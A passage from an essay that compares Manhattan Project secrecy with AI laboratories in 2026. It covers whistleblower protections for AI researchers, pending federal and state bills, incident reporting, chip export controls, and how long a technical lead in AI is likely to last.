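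Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which account is right. The same uncertainty surrounds Groves's inquiry into Szilard in July 1945. When the organization that accuses a critic also holds the evidence and calls it confidential, a fair dismissal looks like retaliation. Other employees have to guess which it was, and Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. *Nächster OpenAI-Mitarbeiter warnt und wirft hin* (Diemer, 2026) reported that another OpenAI employee had left around the same time and criticized the company's handling of safety.

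American law does not yet do much to protect AI researchers who raise concerns. Sayidali and colleagues explain that ordinary whistleblower statutes protect people who report violations of the law, but most of the dangers AI researchers fear come from legal conduct. They also cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, and almost nobody in her position could prove otherwise.

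A federal bill would close part of this gap. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would forbid companies to retaliate against current or former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses through which foreigners could steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger to the public. Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, and it was still pending on 5 November. It is less clear whether the bill would protect a researcher who takes a concern to a private evaluator such as METR.

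Utah considered an AI safety bill that included a right for whistleblowers to sue. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent and then died in the state Senate, after the White House wrote in February to oppose it.

Rules that require companies to report accidents would reduce the need for whistleblowers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting a federal AI bill to expand the reporting of safety incidents. The Democrats, who had just won both houses of Congress, had signalled they would examine what AI companies disclose about such incidents. By contrast, the seven members of Congress who knew about the bomb in 1944 had promised to prevent discussion of it.

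The inference holds for AI laboratories in a limited but important set of cases. Staff can now take general warnings to the public, and executives have responded to them. But a researcher who believes a particular secret design is dangerous is still in much the same position as Szilard. He can't describe the design to outsiders without breaking his confidentiality agreement, and inside the company he has to persuade the people who chose it.

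### How long a technical secret lasts

The Soviet Union tested a bomb about four years after the United States did. Even without Fuchs, it would probably have tested one far sooner than Groves had guessed. Franck's committee had reasoned that rivals already knew the basic science, had the resources, and would try hard once they knew a bomb was possible.

All those reasons apply to AI, and most apply more strongly. Rivals know the technology works because they can use it. Much of the research is public, people move between companies, and a competitor can train on a model's output. A stolen copy of the weights would end a lead at once. The American lead over Chinese companies already looks short, since some American executives worry that a pause would let the Chinese companies get ahead.

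Computing power should be easier to control than information, as Wellerstein says bomb material is. Training and running large models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which a thief can't copy, so chips are the nearest thing AI has to uranium. The American record on controlling chips is uneven, however. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped by then. Chinese developers could also rent computing power on restricted chips through data centres abroad, a loophole that the department moved to close only in November.

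A short lead may be more valuable in AI than it was with the bomb, because AI systems may help to build their successors with little human involvement, whereas plutonium did not help physicists design the next bomb. If this process, called recursive self-improvement, is fast, a laboratory that is six months ahead might pull further away. Nobody has shown that this will happen, and a rival with access to similar models would benefit from the same effect. Trahan's revised bill would require companies to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement.

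History is therefore good evidence that technical secrets give a lead of only a few years, and the lead is probably shorter for AI models, but it does not show that such secrets are worthless. In 1945 officials and scientists mostly agreed that the atomic monopoly would be brief, and Franck, Stimson and Byrnes each had a different idea of how to use it.
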